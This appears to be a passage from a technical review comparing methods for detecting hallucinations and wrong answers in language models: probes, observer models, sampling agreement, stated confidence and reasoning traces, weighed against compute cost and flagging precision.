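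Two studies outside long-form writing also found that probing a model's hidden states had limited advantages over using its outputs. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. On full test sets of factual questions, probes on the model's own hidden states did only slightly better than probes on text embeddings, and on mathematics they did no better. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined how models verify answers. Most of the probes' advantage over the models' verdicts was already present in the output margin, the difference between the model's scores for the possible verdicts. An operator couldn't recover the rest of the advantage from the outputs, but it was only 0.008 to 0.076 AUROC.

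The probes' lead, then, probably comes mostly from training on labels, but neither Han and colleagues nor Obeso and colleagues tested this by training a detector on the text alone. They also did not train one on the results of sampling, which would be the fairest comparison. Such a detector could learn, for example, that disagreement about a date is a stronger sign of a false claim than disagreement about which colleague to mention.

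The labels also have to come from long answers, which are expensive to annotate. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, linear probes trained only on trivia answers, however many, scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia than probes trained on trivia. An operator may therefore be able to use one set of long-answer labels for both long and short answers.

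### Reading another model's answer

If much of the signal is in the text, a detector for long answers doesn't have to run on the model that wrote them, just as PEP doesn't for short answers. A small model could then check a large model's answers.

Han and colleagues' probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.726 on biographies written by that model and 0.700 on those written by the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.773 on the 405-billion-parameter model's biographies, slightly higher than the 0.758 from that model's own probe. Results were worse on biographies by GPT-4o-mini, which is outside the Llama family. Scores there ranged from 0.625 to 0.708, and probes on larger models did better.

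Obeso and colleagues tested probes on every pairing of five models from four families, with one model writing the answers and the other reading them. A probe reading another model's answers usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the answers, and larger models' answers were harder to check. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a true but obscure fact. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether it was trained on labelled answers from its own model or from Llama-3.1-8B, so an operator may be able to reuse published annotations.

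A small model reading an answer may even detect hallucinations better than the model that wrote it. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins in answers by Mistral-7B. One type of classifier scored 0.242 using the hidden states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.221 using Mistral's own, while guessing would score 0.005. With the simplest classifier, Mistral's hidden states did better, scoring 0.172 against 0.130. The test contained only 57 such tokens, and the researchers trained each classifier once, so they call the evidence preliminary.

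*Grounding Probes* reports the most thorough test of an observer. The researchers trained probes on about 15,000 annotated answers from six models and tested them on 2,700 others. The AUROC ranged from 0.879 with the 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with the 14-billion-parameter one. Leaving one of the six models out of training lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02, so a single probe can probably be used on a new model's answers without new labels. Averaging the larger probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised the AUROC to 0.924.

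Pooling the six models inflates these scores. The share of answers containing unsupported statements ranged from 9% to 56% across the models, so a detector gains by recognising the weaker models' writing. When each model was scored separately, the larger probe averaged 0.857, and it scored 0.811 on GPT-4's answers. All six models date from 2023. The test also covers only whether the supplied text supports the answer, which an observer can check without knowing the facts.

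An observer has to read the whole answer, which a probe on the original model does not need to do. In the earlier example of a 2,000-token essay, an 8-billion-parameter observer uses about 33 trillion FLOPs to read the prompt and the essay. A model of the same size needs as much to write the essay, and ten extra essays would take about ten times as much. For the 20-token answer to a passage question, the same observer used more computation than ten extra samples with a shared prompt. An observer therefore compares much better with sampling when answers are long.

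The difference in delay is larger still. At the ideal speeds used earlier, an idle H100 GPU takes almost ten seconds to write the essay and about 0.03 seconds to read it. *Grounding Probes* measured 0.06 to 0.2 seconds per answer on an older A100. If a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the essay, the 8-billion-parameter observer would add only about 11% to the computation. However, the operator needs enough memory to keep the second model loaded, and the observer can flag a false name only after reading the text, whereas a probe on the original model can stop one as it appears.

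## Reasoning models, where every sample is a full chain of thought

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, called a trace, before it answers. The trace often runs to thousands of tokens, in which the model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. The answer may be a single number or letter, so the detector usually has only one thing to score, but each extra sample requires generating another full trace.

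For a 200-token question and a 10,000-token trace, one extra sample nearly doubles the computation even with a shared prompt, and ten extra samples multiply it by 10.8. Attention also adds proportionally more computation as traces get longer. By the formula in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), it adds about 16% to the computation of the earlier 8-billion-parameter model over a 10,000-token trace and about 49% over a 30,000-token one.

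At the ideal speed used earlier, an H100 with no other load would take about 48 seconds to generate the 10,000-token trace. Generating a second trace in parallel would add little delay, but an adaptive detector, which generates traces one at a time, would add about 48 seconds for each further trace.

Comparing the samples takes very little computation because detectors normally compare only the final answers, and comparing two numbers or two letters doesn't require an entailment model. They don't compare the full chains of thought because grouping long chains by meaning typically fails, according to *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025).

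A single trace may already contain some of what sampling would reveal, because the model can consider several answers in it and reject all but one. In one experiment, a DeepSeek model was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Its stated confidence became much more useful when it had to write a long chain of thought first, even on simple factual questions. A second model that read only the chain produced very similar confidence scores, so the stated confidence may just summarise the alternatives considered in the chain.

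### Mixing stated confidence with agreement

If one trace already covers the alternatives, a second might add little. A 2026 study tested this on three open reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Three of its 17 tasks were in mathematics, eight were in science and neighbouring subjects such as economics, and six were mostly in the humanities. The models ended each response with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The researchers generated ten traces per question and used subsets of them to test smaller sample sizes.

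Let K be the number of traces, including the first, so that K = 2 means one extra sample. The final answer is the most common one, and cᵢ is the confidence stated in trace i, divided by 100. The three scores are:

averaged stated confidence = (c₁ + … + c_K) / K

self-consistency = (number of traces that give the final answer) / K

mix = 0.5 × averaged stated confidence + 0.5 × self-consistency

With one trace, self-consistency would be 1 for every question, so it only becomes meaningful at two. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the models and tasks:

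| Score | Traces | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Averaged stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Mix | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Mix | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, the model's stated confidence from one trace beats agreement between two traces, and it takes half the compute. But combining the two signals over two traces beats either signal alone over eight. In science, the second trace raises the AUROC from 0.738 to 0.802, and six more traces add only 0.018. An operator who can sample more than once should therefore draw two traces and have the model state its confidence in both.

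### Why two weak signals help each other

With two traces, self-consistency can only be 1 or 0.5. Its AUROC of 0.666 in science means that the traces disagreed about 33 percentage points more often on wrong answers than on right ones. That is a useful difference, but all the questions on which the traces agree get the same score. Stated confidence can put those questions in order. Here is an invented example with two traces per question, where a higher score means a safer answer:

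| Answer | Grade | Stated confidence | Self-consistency | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.700 |
| B | wrong | 0.60 | 1 | 0.800 |
| C | right | 0.95 | 1 | 0.975 |
| D | right | 0.85 | 1 | 0.925 |

Stated confidence wrongly rates A as safer than D, so it orders three of the four pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 0.75. Self-consistency orders both pairs with A correctly and ties on both pairs with B, which also gives 0.75. The mix orders all four pairs correctly because the model is confident but inconsistent on A, and consistent but not confident on B. If both signals failed on the same answer, mixing them wouldn't help.

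The correlations in the 2026 study fit this explanation. Stated confidence and self-consistency were least correlated when there were few traces and in mathematics, the same conditions in which combining them helped most. The exact weights hardly mattered. At equal weights, a disagreement between two traces lowers the combined score by 0.25, as much as a 50-point drop in average stated confidence. The ranking therefore depends mostly on agreement, and stated confidence mainly breaks ties.

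More elaborate ways of eliciting confidence helped little. The researchers tried prompts that told the model to check its reasoning or reflect on its doubts, and a second pass that rated the whole trace after reading it. The best of these beat the plain request by less than 0.02 in mathematics and the humanities, and none beat it in science. Looking for hedging language in the trace gave the lowest score in all three areas. A second pass also requires reading thousands of tokens and generating new reasoning, so the computation is better used on a second trace.

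### How far these results go

The large gain in mathematics depends heavily on one small test. AIME, a high-school competition, supplied 60 questions, and gpt-oss-20b got about 96% of them right. Its AUROC there depends on only two or three errors, and the AUROC of a single stated confidence had a standard deviation of 0.21. Without AIME, the average AUROC in mathematics rises from 0.737 for one stated confidence to 0.816 for the two-trace mix. This gain of 0.079, instead of 0.129, is much closer to the 0.064 in the other two areas. The two-trace mix would then roughly tie with eight averaged confidences (0.812) while using a quarter as many traces.

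The error bars on most other tasks are small, but they shrink sharply as the budget approaches the ten traces in the pool. Like those of Ciosek and colleagues, they probably leave out most of the variation from the choice of questions.

Fifteen of the 17 tasks are multiple-choice, where two traces can easily agree by luck. Two random guesses match 25% of the time with four options and 10% with ten. But open answers don't guarantee better results. On GSM8K, self-consistency reached only 0.597 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, even with eight traces. That model got 95% of the problems right, so some of its apparent errors might be correct answers that were graded against wrong reference answers, and a detector shouldn't flag those.

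The study also didn't test probes, and all three models are far smaller than the strongest current ones. The majority answer from several traces is right more often than a single answer, a benefit that AUROC doesn't measure. Going from one trace to eight raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.0% in science, and from 66% to 75% for the DeepSeek model on AIME. Two traces don't improve accuracy, because there is no majority when they disagree.

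### When wrong answers agree

Reasoning may also make the remaining errors harder for sampling to find. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the result. The models answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, eight times in each mode.

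For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of those equal to a. If three traces end in the wrong answer 12 and two end in the wrong answer 15, C is (6 + 2) / 20, or 0.4.

Reasoning raised this chance for all ten pairings of a model with a benchmark. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. Several of the ten increases could be random variation, so the evidence is mostly that all ten results went in the same direction. Reasoning also leaves fewer problems with several wrong answers, which could distort the comparison, but the increase also appeared in all nine comparisons limited to problems the model often got wrong both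 with and without reasoning.

If the smaller model gets a problem wrong 80% of the time, a second reasoning trace repeats the first trace's wrong answer with a probability of about 0.8 × 0.51, or 41%. Disagreement between the two therefore exposes the error 59% of the time, compared with 70% without reasoning.

It is still better to leave reasoning on, because the model makes many more mistakes without it. On average, fewer than half the answers were right on 37% of problems without reasoning and 14% with it. Suppose a model makes 30 errors in 100 answers without reasoning, and sampling exposes 70% of them, so nine go undetected. If reasoning cuts the errors to 12, only about five go undetected, even if sampling exposes just 59% of them.

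The same problem affects comparisons of long and short reasoning. Some models, including gpt-oss-20b, have settings for reasoning effort, so an operator could use 10,000 tokens for one long trace or five short ones. Even at equal token counts, the AUROC of each option isn't enough to choose between them. The short traces may get more answers wrong, and a detector can score well by catching easy mistakes that longer reasoning would have avoided. The operator also needs to compare how many undetected errors each option leaves.

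Token probabilities are even less reliable with reasoning models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability was a sign of a right answer when reasoning was off, but of a wrong one when it was on. The chain of thought usually settles the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer's probability may be a poor guide to whether the reasoning was sound. This is consistent with Ou and colleagues' finding that sequence likelihood's ranking dropped when models reasoned first.

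### Probes that read the trace

A probe can check a trace while the model is still writing it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on a model's intermediate answers. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had Gemini 2.0 Flash find and grade the answer in each piece, and saved the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. The probe was a small neural network, though a linear probe often worked well enough.

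Probes on an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on long reasoning traces reached an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K but 0.63 on the puzzles, and the one trained on GSM8K scored 0.56 on the puzzles. Probes on reasoning traces can therefore work across similar kinds of mathematics, but like probes on short answers, they do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

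This type of probe can reduce the total number of tokens a model generates. Zhang and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a high enough probability of being right. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 cut tokens by about 24% and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 cut them by 19% without lowering accuracy. With similar numbers of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe. These reductions come from one model and one dataset, and an operator would have to choose the threshold before seeing the results.

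An operator without access to hidden states can interrupt the trace and make the model give its current answer. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* does this with at most 24 tokens per answer, but the repeated checks added 43% to 83% to the computation of the original trace. Such checks reduce total computation only if stopping early saves more than they add.

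The probe's signal seems more useful for detecting errors than for correcting them. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that linear probes could detect correctness during a search, but that pushing the hidden states in the direction the probes learned didn't consistently improve the reasoning.

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a larger detector called Gnosis, with about 5 million weights. It reads the last layer's hidden states over the whole trace, along with the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on every earlier one. The program compresses both to a fixed size first. They trained it on about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, and compared it with a probe on the final answer token and with Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to score answers. These are the AUROCs for answers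 by Qwen3-1.7B:

| Detector | Competition mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Skywork | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions with up to ten options, wasn't part of the training data. With gpt-oss-20b, the largest model in the study, Gnosis scored 0.85, 0.83 and 0.75. Generating the training data for that model and training the detector took about 12 hours on two A100 GPUs and cost $25.

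Gnosis took about 25 milliseconds per answer whether the limit on the response was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, while Skywork's time grew from 930 to 2,465 milliseconds. Gnosis's constant time probably leaves out the work of collecting and compressing the attention maps, since doubling the length of a response quadruples the size of each map. Fast serving software normally avoids storing these maps.

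Ghasemabadi and Niu didn't test a sampling-based detector, but the 2026 study of stated confidence also used gpt-oss-20b and 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro. Averaged over those subjects, one stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.75, the same as Gnosis, and the mix with two traces had 0.81. The comparison is rough, because the prompts and token limits differed and the Gnosis figure pools the subjects instead of averaging over them. Still, it suggests that on unfamiliar questions a stated confidence, which takes a few extra tokens, may work as well as a trained detector, and that adding a second trace may work better.

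### Checking for trace length

Trace length is a strong alternative to any of these probes, because wrong answers often follow longer traces. Althoubi found that length alone reached an AUROC of 0.965 in one case, but this was for a model without reasoning training. Althoubi cites earlier work that reported 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models. Ghasemabadi and Niu didn't include length among their baselines, so length could account for some of Gnosis's 0.95 in mathematics.

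*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) controls for length. Its score is the average token entropy over the trace, multiplied by how closely the hidden state at the end of the reasoning matches words that express doubt, such as those for ambiguity or missing information. The score requires no training on graded answers. On three reasoning models and four benchmarks, it beat established baselines with and without the length control, and it transferred more reliably than trained detectors.

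A stricter control is a classifier that uses only the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) built one from eleven features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracks. On hard mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, while a probe on the hidden states reached 0.81 for both. The probe's lead was too large to be chance, but it was below the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum meaningful gain.

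Subhnil and colleagues also examined which errors the probe missed. They restarted the model from many points in each wrong trace, usually eight times per point, to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some traces, the model could recover from every point they tested. In others, it could recover until one bad step, and almost every continuation after that failed. In the largest group, it almost never succeeded, even when starting from the question.

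A wrong trace counted as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. For Qwen3-8B, the probe missed 47% of the traces that stayed recoverable and 81% of those with one fatal step. It missed traces on problems the model could almost never solve about as often as those with a fatal step. A second trace has a good chance of exposing an error when the model could still have reached the right answer, but on problems beyond the model's ability it helps only if the wrong answers differ.

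Restarting the model takes far too much compute for routine use. The researchers split traces into steps of at least 400 tokens and tested roughly every second step. A 10,000-token trace with 25 steps would need about 112 continuations. If each continuation ran until the trace reached its original length, they would total about as many tokens as 60 full traces. A probe that could find the fatal step would avoid this extra compute, but none of the individual probes they tested located it more accurately than a simple rule that guesses a late step from the length of the trace.

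## Comparing at equal cost and choosing a detector

To compare detectors at equal compute, we need their scores on the same answers at several levels of compute. Plotting AUROC against compute then gives the frontier described earlier, the options whose AUROC can't be matched with less compute. Ciosek and colleagues report enough scores to draw a frontier, because they tested every number of extra answers from one to ten.

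### Drawing a frontier from one study

The table shows some of their results for Mistral-Small-24B on Natural Questions, the set of real Google queries used in earlier tests. The samples are generated in addition to the user's answer, so N samples take 1 + N generations. The computation column is an estimate for 5-token answers that share the processing of a 50-token prompt, and it excludes the computation needed to compare the answers' meanings.

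| Detector | Generations | Computation | AUROC | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the user's answer | 1 | 1.00 | 0.695 | yes |
| Bayesian estimator, 1 sample | 2 | 1.09 | 0.635 | no |
| Plain semantic entropy, 2 samples | 3 | 1.18 | 0.647 | no |
| Bayesian estimator, 2 samples | 3 | 1.18 | 0.705 | yes |
| Bayesian estimator, 4 samples | 5 | 1.36 | 0.762 | yes |
| Plain semantic entropy, 5 samples | 6 | 1.45 | 0.762 | no |
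| Bayesian estimator, 5 samples | 6 | 1.45 | 0.780 | yes |
| Bayesian estimator, 10 samples | 11 | 1.91 | 0.796 | yes |

With two samples, the Bayesian estimator beats the likelihood score by 0.010 AUROC, and a version of semantic entropy that weights the groups by probability beats it by 0.005. With 800 test questions, half of them answered wrongly, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.018, so both leads could easily be chance. Plain semantic entropy needs three samples to beat the likelihood score, reaching an AUROC of 0.718. With four samples, the Bayesian estimator leads by 0.067, which is hard to explain by chance.

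Each further sample adds less. The second raises the Bayesian score by 0.070, the third and fourth by 0.057 together, and the fifth by 0.018. The next five add only 0.016 together, so an operator who stops at five gets most of the benefit of ten.

Measuring computation instead of counting generations rescales the horizontal axis and keeps the sampling options in the same order, but it changes how attractive they look. Going from the likelihood score to five samples raises AUROC by 0.085. This takes six times as many generations, but only about 45% more computation if the samples share the prompt.

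P(True) scored 0.731 on the same questions, but it takes more than one generation. Ciosek and colleagues followed Farquhar and colleagues' procedure, in which the model first brainstorms alternative answers. The published tables repeat the score for every number of samples, next to the likelihood score, so P(True) can look like a single-pass detector that beats sampling two answers. If the model writes ten alternatives, P(True) should be compared with other detectors at 11 generations, where the Bayesian estimator scores 0.796. P(True) is no longer on the frontier if it needs four or more alternatives. With another model, Llama-2, it scored only between 0.44 and 0.47 on all four datasets.

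Even for one model, the number of samples needed to beat the likelihood score depends on the questions. On SQuAD, Mistral's likelihood score was 0.698, while the Bayesian estimator scored 0.667 with two samples and 0.731 with five. On TriviaQA, ten samples improved on the likelihood score by only 0.025. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, a single sample scored 0.844 and the likelihood 0.645. An operator should therefore plot the frontier using questions like those its users ask.

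### Why one plot can't hold several studies

It would be convenient to add detectors from other papers to this plot, but their scores aren't comparable. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested several detectors on Llama-3.2-3B, and three studies discussed earlier used a version of the same model. All four included TriviaQA:

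| Study | AUROC from one answer's probability | AUROC from a sampling method |
|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues | 0.614 | 0.801 |
| Ou and colleagues | 0.597 | 0.814 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.831 | 0.845 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues | 0.841 | 0.793 |

The sampling scores differ by about 0.05 and the single-answer scores by about 0.24. Pairing the single-answer score from the last row with the sampling score from the first would suggest that extra answers are a waste of money, while pairing the single-answer score from Ou and colleagues with the sampling score from Li and colleagues would give sampling a lead of 0.25. The sampling methods and budgets also differ, but the main cause of these differences is probably the prompts and answer lengths, which affect an answer's probability much more than they affect agreement between answers.

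Two rows of the same table can also have this problem. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' TriviaQA results, the model was right 61% of the time in the likelihood test and 51% in the sample-consistency test. The two detectors therefore scored different sets of answers, which may explain part of the gap between 0.841 and 0.793.

### What the broader comparisons add

Hobelsberger and colleagues' most useful comparison is between the likelihood score and a hybrid called CoCoA, for which the model's accuracy was nearly the same. CoCoA multiplies the negative log-likelihood of the user's answer by its average disagreement with ten samples:

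risk = −ln p(answer) × average disagreement

An answer with a likelihood of 0.2 has a negative log-likelihood of 1.61. If an entailment model scores its average disagreement with the samples at 0.5, the risk is the product, 0.80. If all ten samples agree with the answer, the risk is 0 however unlikely the answer was, so the hybrid can't use low likelihood to detect errors that the model always repeats.

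| Questions | Stated confidence | Likelihood | CoCoA, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.646 | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD | 0.573 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.838 | 0.786 |

The ten samples raised AUROC by at most 0.014. Each dataset had only 310 to 500 answers, so the estimates are imprecise. On BoolQ, for example, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.03. On GSM8K the hybrid's AUROC was 0.052 lower, which is probably a real difference. This may be because entailment models are unreliable at detecting whether two pieces of arithmetic agree.

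Hobelsberger and colleagues recommend likelihood for ranking answers and CoCoA where the score has to match the actual chance of being right. Their results only partly support the second recommendation, since CoCoA had lower calibration error than likelihood on three datasets (0.062 against 0.122 on SQuAD, for example) but higher error on TriviaQA. Accepting only TriviaQA answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy from 61% to 87% while keeping 53% of the answers. They give no such figure for likelihood, so we can't tell whether CoCoA's ten samples were necessary for this improvement.

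They obtained five answers either from five separate runs or from one call that returned several outputs. Sample consistency scored 0.793 both ways on TriviaQA. On SQuAD, it scored 0.758 with separate runs and 0.739 with the single call. If an API charges for the prompt once per call, the single call costs less and seems to lose little detection performance.

Li and colleagues' benchmark, OpenHalDet, covers far more than questions and answers. It has 17 datasets, including summaries, code and tool use, in which the model has to call a program with the right settings. Each cell below gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, then for Qwen3-8B:

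| Task | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT, five samples | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from supplied sources | 0.71, 0.69 | 0.71, 0.68 | 0.78, 0.73 |
| Summaries | 0.64, 0.55 | 0.64, 0.59 | 0.67, 0.65 |
| School mathematics | 0.78, 0.63 | 0.81, 0.68 | 0.83, 0.75 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.64, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.70, 0.76 |
| Code | 0.64, 0.58 | 0.55, 0.59 | 0.71, 0.60 |
| Tool use | 0.83, 0.79 | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.93, 0.90 |
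| Multilingual questions | 0.69, 0.60 | 0.66, 0.65 | 0.68, 0.64 |

The probe, again scored on familiar material, does best of these three detectors on every task except the multilingual questions. Perplexity matches or beats SelfCheckGPT on most tasks with Llama. The code results are weak evidence because the test sets are tiny. One of the two sets has only 33 answers for Llama-3.2-3B, and the 95% interval for perplexity there runs from 0.30 to 0.77.

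Li and colleagues also average the detectors' scores by the access they need, and conclude that more access doesn't guarantee better detection. For Llama-3.2-3B, the averages are 0.661 for detectors that use only text, 0.665 for those that use probabilities and 0.659 for those that use internal states. But an operator deploys a single detector, and the internal-state detectors on that model ranged from 0.567 to 0.755 overall. Which internal-state detector the operator chooses therefore matters much more than these averages suggest.

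The benchmark also includes running times, measured with Llama-3.2-3B on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds per 100 examples, and most detectors with five samples took about 435 to 445, almost 100 times as long. These times seem to exclude generating the user's answer. If five samples per example take about 430 seconds, generating one answer per example takes about 86. Adding that time gives totals of roughly 90 seconds with perplexity and 520 with sampling, a ratio of about 6, as we would expect when the model generates six answers instead of one.

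Reusing saved samples can also distort such a table. One sampling method, SAR, is listed at only 5.1 seconds although it needs the same five extra answers, apparently because it reused samples from an earlier run. A self-evaluation prompt took 174 seconds because the model wrote 68 tokens on average to answer true or false. Reading the probability of the verdict from the first token would avoid most of that.

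### From AUROC to flagged answers

An operator can't work out from AUROC how many answers somebody will have to check. If 10% of 10,000 answers are false, a detector with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 700 of the 1,000 false answers and 900 of the 9,000 true ones. Somebody then has to check 1,600 answers, of which 44% are false, and the other 300 false answers go unnoticed.

With recall r, false-positive rate f and a share e of false answers, the share of flagged answers that are false is

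precision = r × e / (r × e + f × (1 − e))

If only 2% of the answers are false, the same detector flags 1,120 answers, of which 12.5% are false. The operator now has to check eight flagged answers, on average, to find one error. An operator who switches to a more accurate model should therefore expect a larger share of the flagged answers to be false alarms.

When a paper gives only the AUROC, a rough conversion to recall is possible. If the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, then at a 10% false-positive rate

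recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.28)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUROC of 0.71 gives a recall of 31%. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, two detectors with that AUROC caught 30% and 39%, so the estimate can be out by several points. Applied to the frontier for Mistral, and assuming again that 1,000 of 10,000 answers are false, it gives:

| Detector | AUROC | False answers caught | Share of flagged answers that are false |
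|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.695 | 290 | 24% |
| Bayesian estimator, 5 samples | 0.780 | 425 | 32% |
| Bayesian estimator, 10 samples | 0.796 | 455 | 34% |

Sampling five answers per question requires 50,000 extra answers and catches about 135 more errors than the likelihood score does, or one for roughly every 370 answers. Sampling five more per question catches only about 30 further errors, or one for about every 1,600 answers. At the earlier rate of 0.1 cents for ten samples, each extra error caught costs about 4 cents in the first step and about 16 cents in the second.

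Both detectors cost little compared with having people check the flagged answers. At 50 cents a check, reviewing 1,325 flagged answers costs about $660, while drawing five samples for all 10,000 questions costs $5, so the operator should probably buy the better detector. The cheap score may be the better choice if the system responds to a flag with an automatic web search that costs a fraction of a cent, or if it has to answer within half a second.

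An operator sets the threshold using graded answers, and a small set makes it imprecise. If the operator uses 200 correct answers to set a 10% false-positive rate, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%.

*MAM-AI* (2026) ran Lynx-70B, a hallucination detector, on 2,989 answers from a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Lynx caught nearly all the hallucinations, but its precision was low. Only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct, because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 therefore reread every flagged answer to separate the real hallucinations from the rest. A second check like this removes false alarms at a moderate cost, since it covers only the flagged answers, but it can't recover hallucinations that the first detector missed.

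### Sampling only the uncertain answers

The same idea can reduce the cost of sampling. A two-stage detector gives every answer a cheap score and draws samples only for the uncertain share, q. The expected number of generations per question is

1 + q × N

With q = 0.2 and N = 10, this takes an average of 3 generations per question instead of 11. Four in five questions have no added delay. For the rest, sampling starts only after the first answer is complete, so the user waits about twice as long even if the server generates all ten samples in parallel.

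Errors the model is confident about never reach the second stage. Under the bell-curve approximation, a first stage with an AUROC of 0.695 would put only about 42% of the false answers in the most uncertain fifth, so even a perfect second stage would miss the other 58%. If the second stage caught 80% of the errors it received, overall recall would be 0.42 × 0.8, or about 34%.

A fair comparison for this design is two samples for every question, which also takes 3 generations on average. The adaptive budgets described earlier are another, since they also give more samples to uncertain questions. A paper that compares its two-stage detector only with ten samples for every question overstates the detector's efficiency.

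*HalluScan* (2026) sorted 600 answers into eight equal groups by a consistency score. In the least confident group, 73% of the answers were hallucinated, but the most confident group still had 36%. Much of this came from differences between subjects, whose hallucination rates ranged from 2.5% for common-sense questions to 93% for scientific ones. A system that can identify a question's subject could therefore send all scientific answers to the second stage, whatever their scores.

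Sampling may not help with the confident errors even if they reach it. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples for each of the 790 TruthfulQA questions, and on 40% of the questions all ten fell into one group. Disagreement scores are useless on those questions, while token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.603. Liu attributes much of the agreement to training models to follow people's preferences. With Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with a single group was 1.0% before that training and 28.5% after it. The share was far lower in some other models (1.0% for Mistral-7B, for example), so the effect depends on how a developer trains the model.

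Liu responds with a cascade that runs the cheapest check first, then uses different kinds of checks instead of more samples. The first check, token entropy, settles 57% of the questions, and Liu reports cost savings of 57%. But token entropy alone had an AUROC of about 0.52 on all of TruthfulQA, so on questions like these the first stage would choose almost at random which answers to let through. It would be much more useful on GSM8K, where token entropy reached 0.724.

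*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model for the second stage. The detector draws several samples from the first model and measures their average disagreement. It accepts the answer if disagreement is below one threshold and flags it if disagreement is above a second, higher threshold. It samples the second model only when disagreement falls between the two, to check whether the models' answers agree. With ten samples from each model and a fifth of the questions between the thresholds, this takes an average of 13 generations per question instead of 21. The reduction is smaller than in the earlier example because the first stage already requires sampling.

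They trained a neural network on the table of agreement between every pair of samples to estimate the best score any detector could get from it. Existing detectors already came close to that limit on SQuAD and TriviaQA. Adding answers from a second model raised the limit, even when that model was weaker than the one it was checking, Llama-3-70B. So once an operator has several samples, adding a few answers from a different model would probably improve detection more than a better way of scoring the samples or another ten from the same model.

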